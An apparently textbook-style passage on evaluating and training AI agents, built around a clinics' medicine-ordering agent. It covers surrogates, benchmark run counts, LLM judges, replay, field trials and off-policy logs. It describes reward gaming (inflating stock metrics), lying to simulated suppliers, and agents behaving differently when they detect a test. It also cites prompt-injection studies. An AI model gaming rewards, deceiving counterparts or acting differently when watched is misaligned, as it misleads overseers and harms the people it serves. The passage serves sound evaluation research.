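If *A* is the action, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the late result, the first condition is P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*). This means that once the managers know the stock in week 8, also knowing which order the agent placed does not help them predict later shortages.

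The order in week 4 violates the first condition. Buying from the cheapest supplier raises the clinics' stock, which should reduce shortages. But it also leads the rival to cut its own stock, which increases shortages through a path that doesn't involve the clinics' stock. An outbreak would violate the second condition, because stock that lasts ten days in a normal month might then last four.

Correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a reliable surrogate for it. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The drugs also affected survival in some other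 way, which the heartbeat measure did not capture.

### Combining several early measures

Using several early measures makes the first condition more plausible, because together they cover more of the routes by which an action can affect the result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them as follows:

1. Collect old records that contain both the early measures and the late result. The records needn't include the new action.
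2. Use them to fit a formula that predicts the late result from the early measures. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Try the new action on a randomly chosen group, leave another group alone, and record the early measures for both.
4. Apply the formula to both groups. The difference between their average predictions is the estimated effect on the late result.

Suppose the clinics' old records give this formula:

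predicted clinic-days of shortage = 120 − (3 × days of stock) − (20 × number of suppliers with stock to sell).

If concentrating the orders leads to 25 days of stock and one supplier able to sell, the prediction is 25 clinic-days. If splitting them evenly leads to 20 days of stock and two suppliers able to sell, the prediction is 20 clinic-days. The managers would prefer the single supplier based on stock alone, but the even split based on the index.

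Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at several sites in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years from employment rates in the first year and a half. The standard errors were 35 per cent smaller than when they used all nine years of data, because later employment depends partly on luck unrelated to the programme, and the prediction leaves much of that luck out.

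The test is encouraging, but the researchers could check their answer because the nine years had already passed, and nobody has nine years of results from a new agent. The method also depends on relevant past records, which are scarcest where effects are hardest to observe. *Assessing Non-Kinetic Effects in Support of Military Operations* (Chojnacki and Harrell, June 2026) proposed measuring effects on morale and perception by combining signs such as social media posts, leaders' behaviour and the positions of forces. A staff with no record of what followed such signs in the past would have to guess how much weight to give each one.

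### When the surrogate becomes the reward

A surrogate that works well for judging an agent can stop working once the agent is trained to improve it. In the clinics' old records, a clinic with plenty of stock usually had a manager who ordered the right things. An agent rewarded for days of stock can instead raise that number by buying large amounts of items that nobody uses, counting boxes that are about to expire, or sending medicines to clinics that don't need them. The old link between stock and shortages then no longer holds, which violates the second condition.

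This can happen even if the agent has no tendency to cheat. Suppose each plan's score on the surrogate is its true value plus an error, and that true values and errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The true value of a plan that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points above average. An agent that searches more plans will find higher scores, but half of the advantage will still be error. If very large errors are more common than very large real improvements, the share due to error grows as the search continues.

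People respond to rewards in similar ways. A former Special Forces officer told Livieratos that leaving body counts off briefing slides put an officer's career at risk. Congress also rewarded the command, whose personnel roughly doubled between 2001 and 2020 while the armed forces as a whole shrank slightly. The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly warned that soldiers might start to treat the count as the objective and lose the campaign even while doing well on that measure.

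Developers can reduce the problem by judging an agent on measures that played no part in its reward, and by rechecking the link with results from the current agent. Chen and colleagues point out that the first precaution can fail. Researchers increasingly use step-by-step scores both to train and to evaluate long-running agents, and if both sets of scores rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, the evaluation may miss the faults that training introduced.

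### How many runs a test needs

Developers also test agents before deploying them. Simulated businesses are useful for long tests because a computer can simulate a year of trading quickly and the final balance gives a clear score. Vending-Bench 2 and YC-Bench each simulate a year of running a business. Tests with real businesses are slower and harder to repeat, and the businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench ran for only 77 hours.

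When two agents are compared on only a few runs, the worse one can easily rank higher. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. If each gets five runs, the worse agent will score higher about 26 per cent of the time and tie another 24 per cent.

The number of runs needed depends on how much risk of error the tester accepts. The usual choice is 5 per cent significance, which means that the test will wrongly report a difference between equally good agents 5 per cent of the time. The usual power is 80 per cent, which means that the test will detect a real difference of the stated size 80 per cent of the time. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs of each agent is roughly

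(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 50 and 60 per cent, the formula gives about 385 runs. A slightly more exact version, used for the other figures below, gives about 390.

| Success rates | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 70% | about 93 |
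| 50% and 90% | about 20 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The same reasoning applies to final balances. In Vending-Bench 2, the published spreads are about $1,100 for GPT-6 Astra and $2,100 for Claude Opus 5. If these are standard deviations, four runs of each model would be enough to detect a gap as large as the $4,333 between their average balances, so five runs are good evidence that Astra is better at this test. Detecting the $245 gap between Claude Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.7 would take about 750 runs of each.

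Published work often ignores variation between runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than this variation.

Long runs make large samples expensive. At $1,000 each, 390 real businesses would need $390,000 of capital for every agent tested, and the companies might compete for the same customers. In a simulator, testers can compare two agents with fewer runs by giving both the same sequence of outbreaks and price changes. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of runs. The saving is smaller when the simulated suppliers react to the agents, because the two runs soon contain different events. Extra runs of one scenario can't replace runs of other scenarios, because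 an agent may do well in one for reasons that don't apply to the others.

Testers also need large samples to detect rare disasters. An agent that causes a disaster in 45 per cent of its runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing five runs without one. To rule out a disaster rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about 300 runs without a disaster.

### Scoring part of a long task

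A pass-or-fail result discards most of the information in a long run. An agent that completes 39 of 40 steps and then sends medicines to the wrong clinic scores zero, the same as an agent that never started. Partial scoring gives credit for intermediate steps, so testers learn more from each run, including where the agent failed. It can also reveal harm that doesn't show in the final result, such as an unapproved payment to a supplier that the agent made to meet its target.

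But partial scores need weights, which brings back the problem of arbitrary averages. If every step counts equally, an agent that completes 39 of the 40 steps in a delivery scores 97.5 per cent, even if the patients get nothing. Testers can avoid that mistake by reporting the final result separately from the steps. A fixed list of steps also penalises an agent that finds a better route, and separate reporting doesn't solve that.

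Testers often use another language model as a judge to score these steps. Richard and colleagues collect evidence against relying on such judges. In the first benchmark that compared them with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording a judge's instructions changed its verdicts even when the meaning stayed the same. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. An ordinary program is safer for some steps, such as checking that an approval came before a payment, because it can do this regardless of what the agent wrote.

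Checks on the final result can also be weak. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the published solutions to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair software, passed because the tests were weak or because the models had seen the answers in training.

### Simulated people and agents that notice a test

A simulated business is only as realistic as the customers and suppliers in it. If the suppliers never check what an agent says about competitors' prices, lying about those prices raises the agent's score every time. The test then favours a tactic that could ruin a real business, and training in the same simulator would reinforce that tactic.

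One OpenAI model made thousands of dollars in a simulated year, and a later one lost money in all five of its real businesses. The gap doesn't measure the simulator's error, because the real businesses ran for only 77 hours and the task was to start an online shop, not run a vending machine. Testers could check the simulator better by comparing individual reactions in it with real records, such as how much and how soon suppliers raise their prices after winning most of a customer's orders. Where there are no records, testers can vary the suppliers' behaviour, much as Davis varied the invading army's breaking point. If one agent comes first only when suppliers never raise prices, testers shouldn't rely on the ranking.

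An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Both models and people did better with records of agents at work than with chats. Newer models are much more capable, so testers should expect them to notice at least as often.

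Long simulations give an agent many clues that it is being tested, such as suppliers who answer at once in the middle of the night. These clues could bias the results in either direction. An agent that expects a grader may behave better than it would in real use. Another may lie to suppliers because it thinks they are characters in a game, but would be honest with real ones. Testers can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but an agent may notice the test without mentioning it. They can also remove the clues they know about and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

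### Testing agents for military command

Armed forces now face these problems with their own agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing". In August, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence such testing could justify. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

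One assumption is that testers can sort a system's possible actions into classes and test an example from each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments, so a tester might test only the harmless one.

Another assumption, that test results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system, can fail when an agent accumulates memories. For example, an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group passes its memory, including its own earlier inferences, from one watch to the next. After a month the software version is the same, but the agent's behaviour depends on memories it didn't have during the test.

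Testers also assume that the objective stays fixed. If an agent reorders a commander's priorities, the output can look the same whether the agent responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wants.

Richard and colleagues conclude that an agent can pass all the required tests without giving anyone good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. They recommend replacing broad claims about a whole system with ten narrower ones. For example, testers would show that an agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting. This idea comes from automated driving, where developers specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. Testers would also show that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the agent's final answer looks acceptable. Software would check high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent could take them. Test evidence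 would expire under specified conditions, and a named owner would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

The clinics could use the same approach. The managers might need hundreds of runs in a realistic simulator to support the claim that the agent will keep every clinic supplied. It is much easier to ensure that the agent never places more than 60 per cent of its orders for a critical medicine with one supplier, because a few lines of software can block any order that breaks the rule. That rule would have stopped the order in week 4, but rules like it prevent only failures that someone thought of in advance.

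Richard and colleagues illustrate their proposals with five command scenarios, but state that "no empirical testing has been conducted". They infer most of the ways agents weaken the eight assumptions from the general properties of agents, and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. They also recognise that their comparison with driving is limited because an enemy, unlike a road, looks for conditions the designers left out. They don't assess methods for the eighth assumption, that a human operator can understand the agent and intervene in time, because that would require studies of human operators and a stable baseline for the agent's behaviour.

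## Estimating what an action changed

To find out whether the order in week 4 caused any shortages, the managers of the 40 clinics have to estimate how many there would have been if the agent had ordered differently.

### What the estimate compares

With slightly simplified symbols, Zhang defines the counterfactual contrast as

Δ = E[*R*(*a*) − *R*(*a*′) | *z*, *q*, *ρ*].

*R* is the result of a run, *a* is the action the agent took, and *a*′ is the alternative. E means the average over everything left to chance. The other letters stand for things that anyone asking the question has to specify:

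- *z* is the state just before the action, which must be the same for both actions.
- *q* is the rule that picks the alternative. It can name one action or draw at random from several.
- *ρ* covers everything afterwards: how the agent continues to behave, how long people keep counting results, how they score them, and how chance enters.

They also have to say what unit they are judging, such as one message, one order or a month of orders.

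Suppose *R* counts clinic-days of shortage, so a positive contrast means the action did harm. The table compares the concentrated order in week 4 with several alternatives, using invented averages.

| Alternative | Agent's later behaviour | Counted until | Concentrated order | Alternative | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Unchanged | Week 26 | 140 | 110 | +30 |
| No order that week | Unchanged | Week 26 | 140 | 190 | −50 |
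| Even split | Unchanged | Week 9 | 12 | 18 | −6 |
| Even split | Returns to the rival if the price rises | Week 26 | 105 | 100 | +5 |

All four contrasts are correct. The order did harm compared with an even split, but it was much better than ordering nothing. A manager who stopped counting in week 9 would miss the price rise in week 10 and conclude that the order had helped. The last row suggests that most of the harm came from the agent's failure to react to the higher price.

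People should choose the alternative before they look at the action, because the answer depends so much on it. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* that choosing the alternative afterwards can make a bad decision look good. For example, someone defending the clinics' agent could always compare its orders with no order at all.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that deleting an agent's message measures the value of having that agent present, while replacing the message measures the value of what it wrote. The two tests can give different results even when repeated many times, because a second agent that checks the clinics' orders may behave very differently when it receives no order than when it receives a different one.

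### Replaying from a saved state

Replay gives the strongest evidence. A tester restores the state before the action, lets the agent take the original action in one branch and the alternative in another, and compares the results. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the contrast, meaning that it has no tendency to be too high or too low, if the following conditions hold:

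1. Both branches start from the same state, including anything hidden that affects the result.
2. The agent can really take both actions in that state.
3. Both branches use the same later behaviour, horizon, scoring and rules for chance events.

Giving a model the text of its earlier run doesn't meet the first condition. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results. If it reads the same text again, it recalculates them, and the new numbers can differ slightly because the computer rounds as it adds, and the order in which it adds depends on what else it is processing. A tiny difference can change the next word, and then everything after it.

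Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much it matters whether a model resumes from stored calculations or from text alone. Matteson took language models' solutions to school maths problems and cut them at words where the model had nearly chosen a different one. He then ran continuations from both words to estimate whether the chosen word had helped, hurt or made no difference. He made each estimate three times, twice from the stored calculations and once from the text alone. The main test covered words for which at least one of the three estimates found an effect. The two estimates from stored calculations disagreed in 15 per cent of these cases, while the estimate from text disagreed with the first of them in 34 per cent.

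The errors averaged close to zero, so text is often good enough for estimating an average over many words. It is less suitable for identifying the few words that determined the result. When Matteson used software that fixes the order of the sums, all three runs matched in every case.

The state of a tool-using agent's environment usually matters more than rounding. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes common set-ups in which a rollback undoes an agent's changes to files but does not reset running programs, so the files and programs no longer match.

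Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that their snapshots had left out the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. They had saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. Each restored copy had the same digital fingerprint as the original, but the continuations differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and for 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The copies all agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the error. The differences disappeared once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too.

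The paper recommends measuring how often a restored run matches the original before drawing any conclusion from a replay. Its experiment doesn't show how often mismatches lead to wrong conclusions, because a fixed script chose the actions and the final scores never differed.

Recorded text can be enough to estimate what an action changed if it contains everything that matters. Chen, Sun and colleagues studied teams of agents that read only recorded messages, and sorted the influences on a run into three kinds: recorded, random and hidden. A tester can restore recorded influences from the text and redraw random ones from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. Hidden influences are neither recorded nor redrawn, so when they are present the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. For a team of two agents, the researchers ranked alternative messages by running each one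 four times. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a more careful ranking from 16 runs, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the messages' value.

The clinics' suppliers are a hidden influence because a snapshot can include the agent's notes and unpaid invoices, but not the rival's warehouse or what its manager remembers. The managers could replay week 4 with simulated suppliers, but the answer would be about the simulation. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes labelling such experiments to make this clear. It adds that branching from a saved state doesn't prove causation by itself, because the tester still has to state what was held fixed, repeat the runs and consider other causes.

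A replay can also change the wrong thing. If a tester deletes the week-4 order from the agent's notes but leaves the order with the supplier, the replay measures the effect of reading about the order, not of placing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test called ChainSWE that changed the software the agents worked on instead of their notes. Coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when they started each repair from a correct version of the software, but 36.5 per cent when they started from the version left by earlier repairs.

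### How many continuations a replay needs

Most single actions change the chance of success only slightly, and small changes take many runs to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time after the alternative and 52 per cent after the original action. With the same significance and power as in the tests of whole agents, the number of continuations needed on each side is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.50 × 0.50) + (0.52 × 0.48)] ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

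Judging one action this way takes nearly 20,000 runs, which is feasible for a short simulated task but not for a year of simulated trading.

Giving both branches the same luck reduces the number of runs needed. A tester who pairs the runs needs roughly 7.84 × *d* ÷ 0.02² pairs, where *d* is the share of pairs in which one branch succeeds and the other fails. With independent luck, *d* is about 50 per cent, which again gives 9,800. If shared luck reduces *d* to 4 per cent, about 780 pairs are enough.

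In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) applied this to agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so they used the same random numbers at matching places in both branches. The share of estimates with the wrong sign fell from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent. In the best case, an effect half as large requires twice as many pairs, instead of four times as many. The saving depends on getting the same answer to the same query, which a human supplier may not give.

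Another way to save runs is to replay only some of the actions. Meng and colleagues first predict the effect of every action, then replay a random selection and use the results to correct the predictions. Suppose they predict that an order prevented 2 clinic-days of shortage, but a replay would show that it prevented 5. The tester replays the order with a probability of 0.1. If the tester replays it, the corrected estimate is 2 + (5 − 2) ÷ 0.1 = 32. Otherwise, the estimate stays at 2. Both estimates are wrong, but their average, weighted by probability, is correct: (0.1 × 32) + (0.9 × 2) = 5.

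In an artificial task with known answers, this kind of correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067, on a scale where success counts as 1. It works well for averages over many actions, but a corrected estimate of 32 for a particular order doesn't justify blaming the agent for that order.

### Randomising in the field

Nobody can restore real suppliers to an earlier state, but the managers can randomly choose which clinics use the agent. The two groups of clinics will then be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. This trial estimates the agent's average effect, so it can't show the effect of the order in week 4.

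Suppose the agent runs 20 clinics and people run the other 20. The number of days with a shortage varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 10. The smallest difference that the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is

2.8 × 10 × √(2 ÷ 20) ≈ 9 days.

If clinics without the agent average 15 days of shortage, the agent would have to prevent well over half of them for the effect to be detectable. Adjusting for each clinic's shortages in the previous half-year would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 6 days, if those shortages have a correlation of 0.7 with the current ones. Without this adjustment, detecting a difference of 3 days would take about 175 clinics on each side.

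Online shops can run much larger trials. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a trial on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Software randomly assigned each visitor to no agent, to a sales agent called Javo, or to a general-purpose model with the same tools and interface. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got human staff instead. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with no agent. Among visitors who started a chat, the share who bought or signed up was 21.6 per cent higher with Javo than with the other model, and about the same as with human staff (11.26 per cent for Javo and 11.20 per cent for staff). For a shop that already has good staff, the comparison with staff matters most.

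The comparison with staff is also the least reliable. The staff used each site's usual chat window and Javo used its own, so different kinds of people may have started chats. Randomising the visitors didn't balance the smaller group who chose to chat. Tannenbaum also works for the company that makes Javo.

A trial's precision depends heavily on how many separate assignments it makes. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that covered 680,676 customer-service chats but randomised only the 647 workers who handled them. Chats handled by the same worker tend to be alike, and if the correlation between them were 0.01, the 680,676 chats would give about as much information as 59,000 unrelated ones.

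Even a large trial can miss a useful effect if the outcome it measures is rare. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, of an AI system that commented on clinicians' notes and so acted as an adviser rather than an agent. According to the medical information service epocrates, diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of cases with the system and 2.0 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.8 percentage points. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because patients of the same clinician resemble one another. The system might therefore have prevented a fifth of the failures without the trial detecting it.

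### When the two groups share suppliers

The comparison between clinics assumes that the agent's orders affect only its own clinics, which is false if both groups buy from the same suppliers. Suppose every clinic would have had 15 days of shortage without the agent. The agent orders early and gets medicines that the other clinics would have bought, so its own clinics have 10 days of shortage each and the others have 20. The trial shows a benefit of 10 days, although the total days of shortage haven't changed. If all 40 clinics adopted the agent, shortages would not fall overall.

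A trial can also underestimate harm. If the agent's orders lead a supplier to raise its price for everybody, both groups pay the higher price and the trial shows no harm.

One remedy is to randomise groups of clinics that share suppliers. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) similarly recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to fit how people use the system. For example, the 40 clinics might form eight groups of five, each with its own suppliers, with the agent running four of the groups. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable difference rises from 9 days to at least 13. Grouping removes the bias only if the groups don't share suppliers with each other, so it can't help if every clinic buys from one national wholesaler.

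A trial in Zambia shows another way to handle shared supply. *Improving Supply Chain for Essential Drugs in Low-Income Countries* compared ways of distributing medicines to 439 health facilities in 24 districts. Sending packages prepared for each clinic straight through the district stores greatly reduced the number of days clinics were out of stock. *The Impact of Inventory Management on Stock-Outs of Essential Drugs* notes that special purchasing kept the central warehouse well supplied with the medicines under study, so improving supply in one district was unlikely to cause shortages in another. For the same reason, the trial can't show how the new system would work when the central warehouse runs short.

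The managers could instead run a switchback experiment, in which they randomly choose either the agent or human buyers to buy for all 40 clinics in each period. Clinics would no longer compete with clinics under different management, but one period can affect the next. Medicines that the agent buys in March may prevent shortages in April, when human buyers are in charge.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how such carry-over affects estimation error in systems where the influence of the past gradually fades. Halving the error requires an experiment four times as long without carry-over, but eight times as long with carry-over under the standard design. Discarding the results from the start of each period removes most of this disadvantage.

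The order in week 4 led to a price rise in week 10, so the clinics' managers would have to discard at least the first six weeks of data after each switch. With eight-week periods, they would get only three periods in 26 weeks, each with at most two usable weeks. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists large carry-over and rapid change among the conditions that can make the design unsuitable.

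Shorter periods wouldn't solve the problem. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains that a switchback can produce many observations from few independent assignments. Six four-week periods, three under the agent and three under people, can be scheduled in only 20 ways. Even with 6,720 clinic-days of data, and even if the agent did better in all three of its periods, a two-sided test that compared the actual schedule with all the others couldn't give a p-value below 0.10.

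### Learning from existing logs

Analyzing logs is cheaper than running a trial, but the agent chose its actions for reasons that may also have affected the results. Suppose the clinics have records of 200 orders. The table shows the average clinic-days of shortage that followed each kind of order.

| Supply at the time | Concentrated order | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 4 (90 orders) | 2 (10 orders) |
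| Scarce | 16 (10 orders) | 12 (90 orders) |
| All orders | 5.2 | 11 |

Concentrated orders did worse both when supply was plentiful and when it was scarce. They look much better overall because the agent mostly concentrated its orders when shortages were unlikely anyway. The same problem made bombed hamlets in Vietnam hard to compare with others until Dell and Querubin found a rounding rule that decided some of the bombing almost by chance.

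Zhang gives two conditions for estimating a causal effect from logs. First, there must be no hidden common cause, meaning that among cases that look the same in the records, the agent's choice is unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. If the logs above didn't include supply, nobody could have corrected the comparison. Second, both actions must have been possible in every kind of case. If the agent never split its orders when supply was plentiful, the logs wouldn't show what happens when it does. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more logs from the same agent doesn't fix this.

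Even a simple count can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 runs that tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions. Online services delivered the instructions in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that such services are especially dangerous. After adjustment, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for attacks through online services as for attacks through local files, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Attacks through online services could easily have been less effective, equally effective or more effective.

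The effects of an action are in one way easier to estimate for an AI agent than for a person. An agent often picks its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on its input. If its developers save the whole input and the probabilities, they know how likely each choice was and that only the input and chance influenced it. In practice, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes, logs may mix different models, prompts and versions, and then nobody knows the probabilities.

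### Why reweighting fails over long runs

Analysts can use an old agent's logs to estimate how a new agent would do if they know how likely each agent is to take the recorded actions. They give more weight to runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce than the old agent. For each step in a run, they divide the new agent's probability of taking the recorded action by the old agent's probability. They then multiply these ratios to get the run's weight.

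Suppose that at each step the old agent chose the first of two suppliers with probability 2/7, and the new one would choose it with probability 3/7. The ratio is 1.5 when the old agent chose the first supplier and 0.8 when it chose the second. Its average is 1, but the average of its square, called the second moment, is

(2/7 × 1.5²) + (5/7 × 0.8²) = 1.1.

If the steps are independent, the second moment for the whole run is the product of the steps' second moments. At 1.1 per step, it is about 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50 and 13,800 after 100. Dividing the number of logged runs by the second moment gives a rough measure of how many runs of the new agent they are worth. By this measure, 10,000 logged runs of 100 steps are worth less than one run of the new agent. A few runs with very large weights would determine the estimate.

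*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) calls this exponential growth a long-standing problem. Some methods weight each step separately, and others weight the situations an agent reaches instead of its whole path. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that neither approach always reduces the variance, though both can reduce it greatly under the right conditions.

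The problem is much smaller when the question is about one action. An analyst comparing a concentrated order with an even split, with the same agent making all later decisions, has to reweight only that one choice. Long logs can therefore help evaluate a common decision even when they are almost useless for judging a new agent.

### Two worlds with the same records

Without those conditions, logs may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an example of two possible worlds. In a version for the clinics, the agent gets a phone call before each order recommending one of two suppliers, North half the time and South the other half. The agent always follows the advice, and every order succeeds. The log records the order and the result, but not the call.

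| Phone call | Order in the log | Result in the log | Other supplier, world 1 | Other supplier, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use North" | North | Success | South would fail | South would succeed |
| "Use South" | South | Success | North would succeed | North would fail |

In world 1, North would always succeed and South would succeed half the time, so choosing North raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In world 2, these success rates are swapped, so choosing North lowers the chance by 50 points. The logs are identical in both worlds, so an analyst could not tell them apart even with a million more orders.

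Recording the phone calls wouldn't be enough either, because the agent always follows the advice and so never uses South after a call that recommends North. The managers would have to run a small experiment in which the agent occasionally ignores the advice.

### Tracing a single case

The shortage in week 15 happened only once, so it needs a different method. Historians and political scientists often study single cases by process tracing. They list the possible explanations, work out what evidence each one should have left between the cause and the result, and look for it. The most useful evidence is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

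Suppose the managers want to know whether the order in week 4 made the rival supplier cut its stock.

| Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|
| The rival had already decided on the cut in week 2 | The order didn't cause the decision |
| The rival's stock fell between weeks 4 and 10 | Little, since most other explanations predict this too |
| In week 5 the rival's manager wrote that the cut was due to losing the clinics' orders | Strong support for the explanation |
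| The rival's files don't mention the clinics | Depends on whether the manager would have written about them |

The managers can express the strength of the evidence as a probability. Suppose they initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the lost orders caused the cut. If the message in week 5 is nine times as likely under that explanation as under the others, the chance rises to 90 per cent. It shouldn't rise to 100, because a manager might blame a lost customer for a mistake of his own.

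Process tracing can rule out an explanation by showing that the supposed cause came too late or that a necessary step never happened. It can also show that a cause was too small to matter. For example, if treating the outbreak took more medicine than the two suppliers together could have held under an even split, splitting the order couldn't have prevented every shortage.

It is much harder to show that the shortage wouldn't have happened without the order. Even if the order clearly made the rival cut its stock, other customers might have bought the extra medicine before week 15. The rival's records can make that seem more or less likely, but they can't show sales that never took place. Process tracing also compares only the explanations that someone has thought of.

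Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that even a reader with the complete trajectory can't tell an error that caused a failure from one that merely came before it. They cite a study of 150 trajectories in which agents often failed to check their work properly even in successful runs. A reader who saw only the failures might have blamed inadequate checks for all of them.

### Choosing a route

The choice depends mainly on what the managers can restore or randomise:

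1. State the action, the alternative, the later behaviour and the horizon before looking at the results.
2. If everything that affects the result can be restored, use replay. Check first that a restored run matches the original, and calculate how many continuations are needed.
3. If people or markets react, randomise in the field. Choose units large enough to contain most of the reactions, and calculate the smallest detectable difference before starting.
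4. If only logs are available, check that they include the reasons for the agent's choices and examples of both actions. Use them for single decisions before trying to judge a whole new agent.
5. If the event happened once and nobody can replay it, trace the process and report which explanations the evidence rules out.

A language model can also estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang treats such an estimate as a prediction rather than a causal finding, unless someone has checked similar estimates against real replays or trials.

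The managers can also prepare for later questions while the agent is working. When two orders look about equally good, the managers can let the agent choose between them at random and record the probabilities. This risks little because neither order looks clearly worse, and the logs for those decisions will meet both of Zhang's conditions. The week 4 order wouldn't have been chosen at random if the agent thought it was clearly the best.

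## Assigning credit to actions during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a program or a person scores the results, and an algorithm makes the actions from high-scoring runs more likely. When only the whole run has a score, the algorithm still needs a rule for how much to raise or lower the probability of each action in it.

### From a result to a change in behaviour

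Most current methods use a policy gradient. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give its standard form, written here with slightly different symbols:

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[ Σₜ *A*ₜ ∇ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ; *θ*) ].

- *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *J*(*θ*) is the average reward the agent earns with them.
- ∇ gives the direction in which to change *θ* to increase a quantity fastest.
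- *s*ₜ is everything the agent can read at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action it takes, and *π* is the probability of that action.
- *A*ₜ, the advantage, is the credit for the action. Positive credit makes the action more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely.
- Σₜ adds up the steps of a run, and E averages over runs.

Credit assignment methods differ mainly in how they calculate *A*ₜ. The simplest gives every step the reward of the whole run minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other runs. Without a baseline, training would reinforce every action in a run that scored 60, even if the agent usually scores 80.

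This crude way of assigning credit is right on average. Because an agent picks its actions partly at random, with probabilities that depend only on its input, each step is a randomised experiment. Provided the runs don't affect one another, an action will average more reward than its alternatives over many runs only if it leads to better results.

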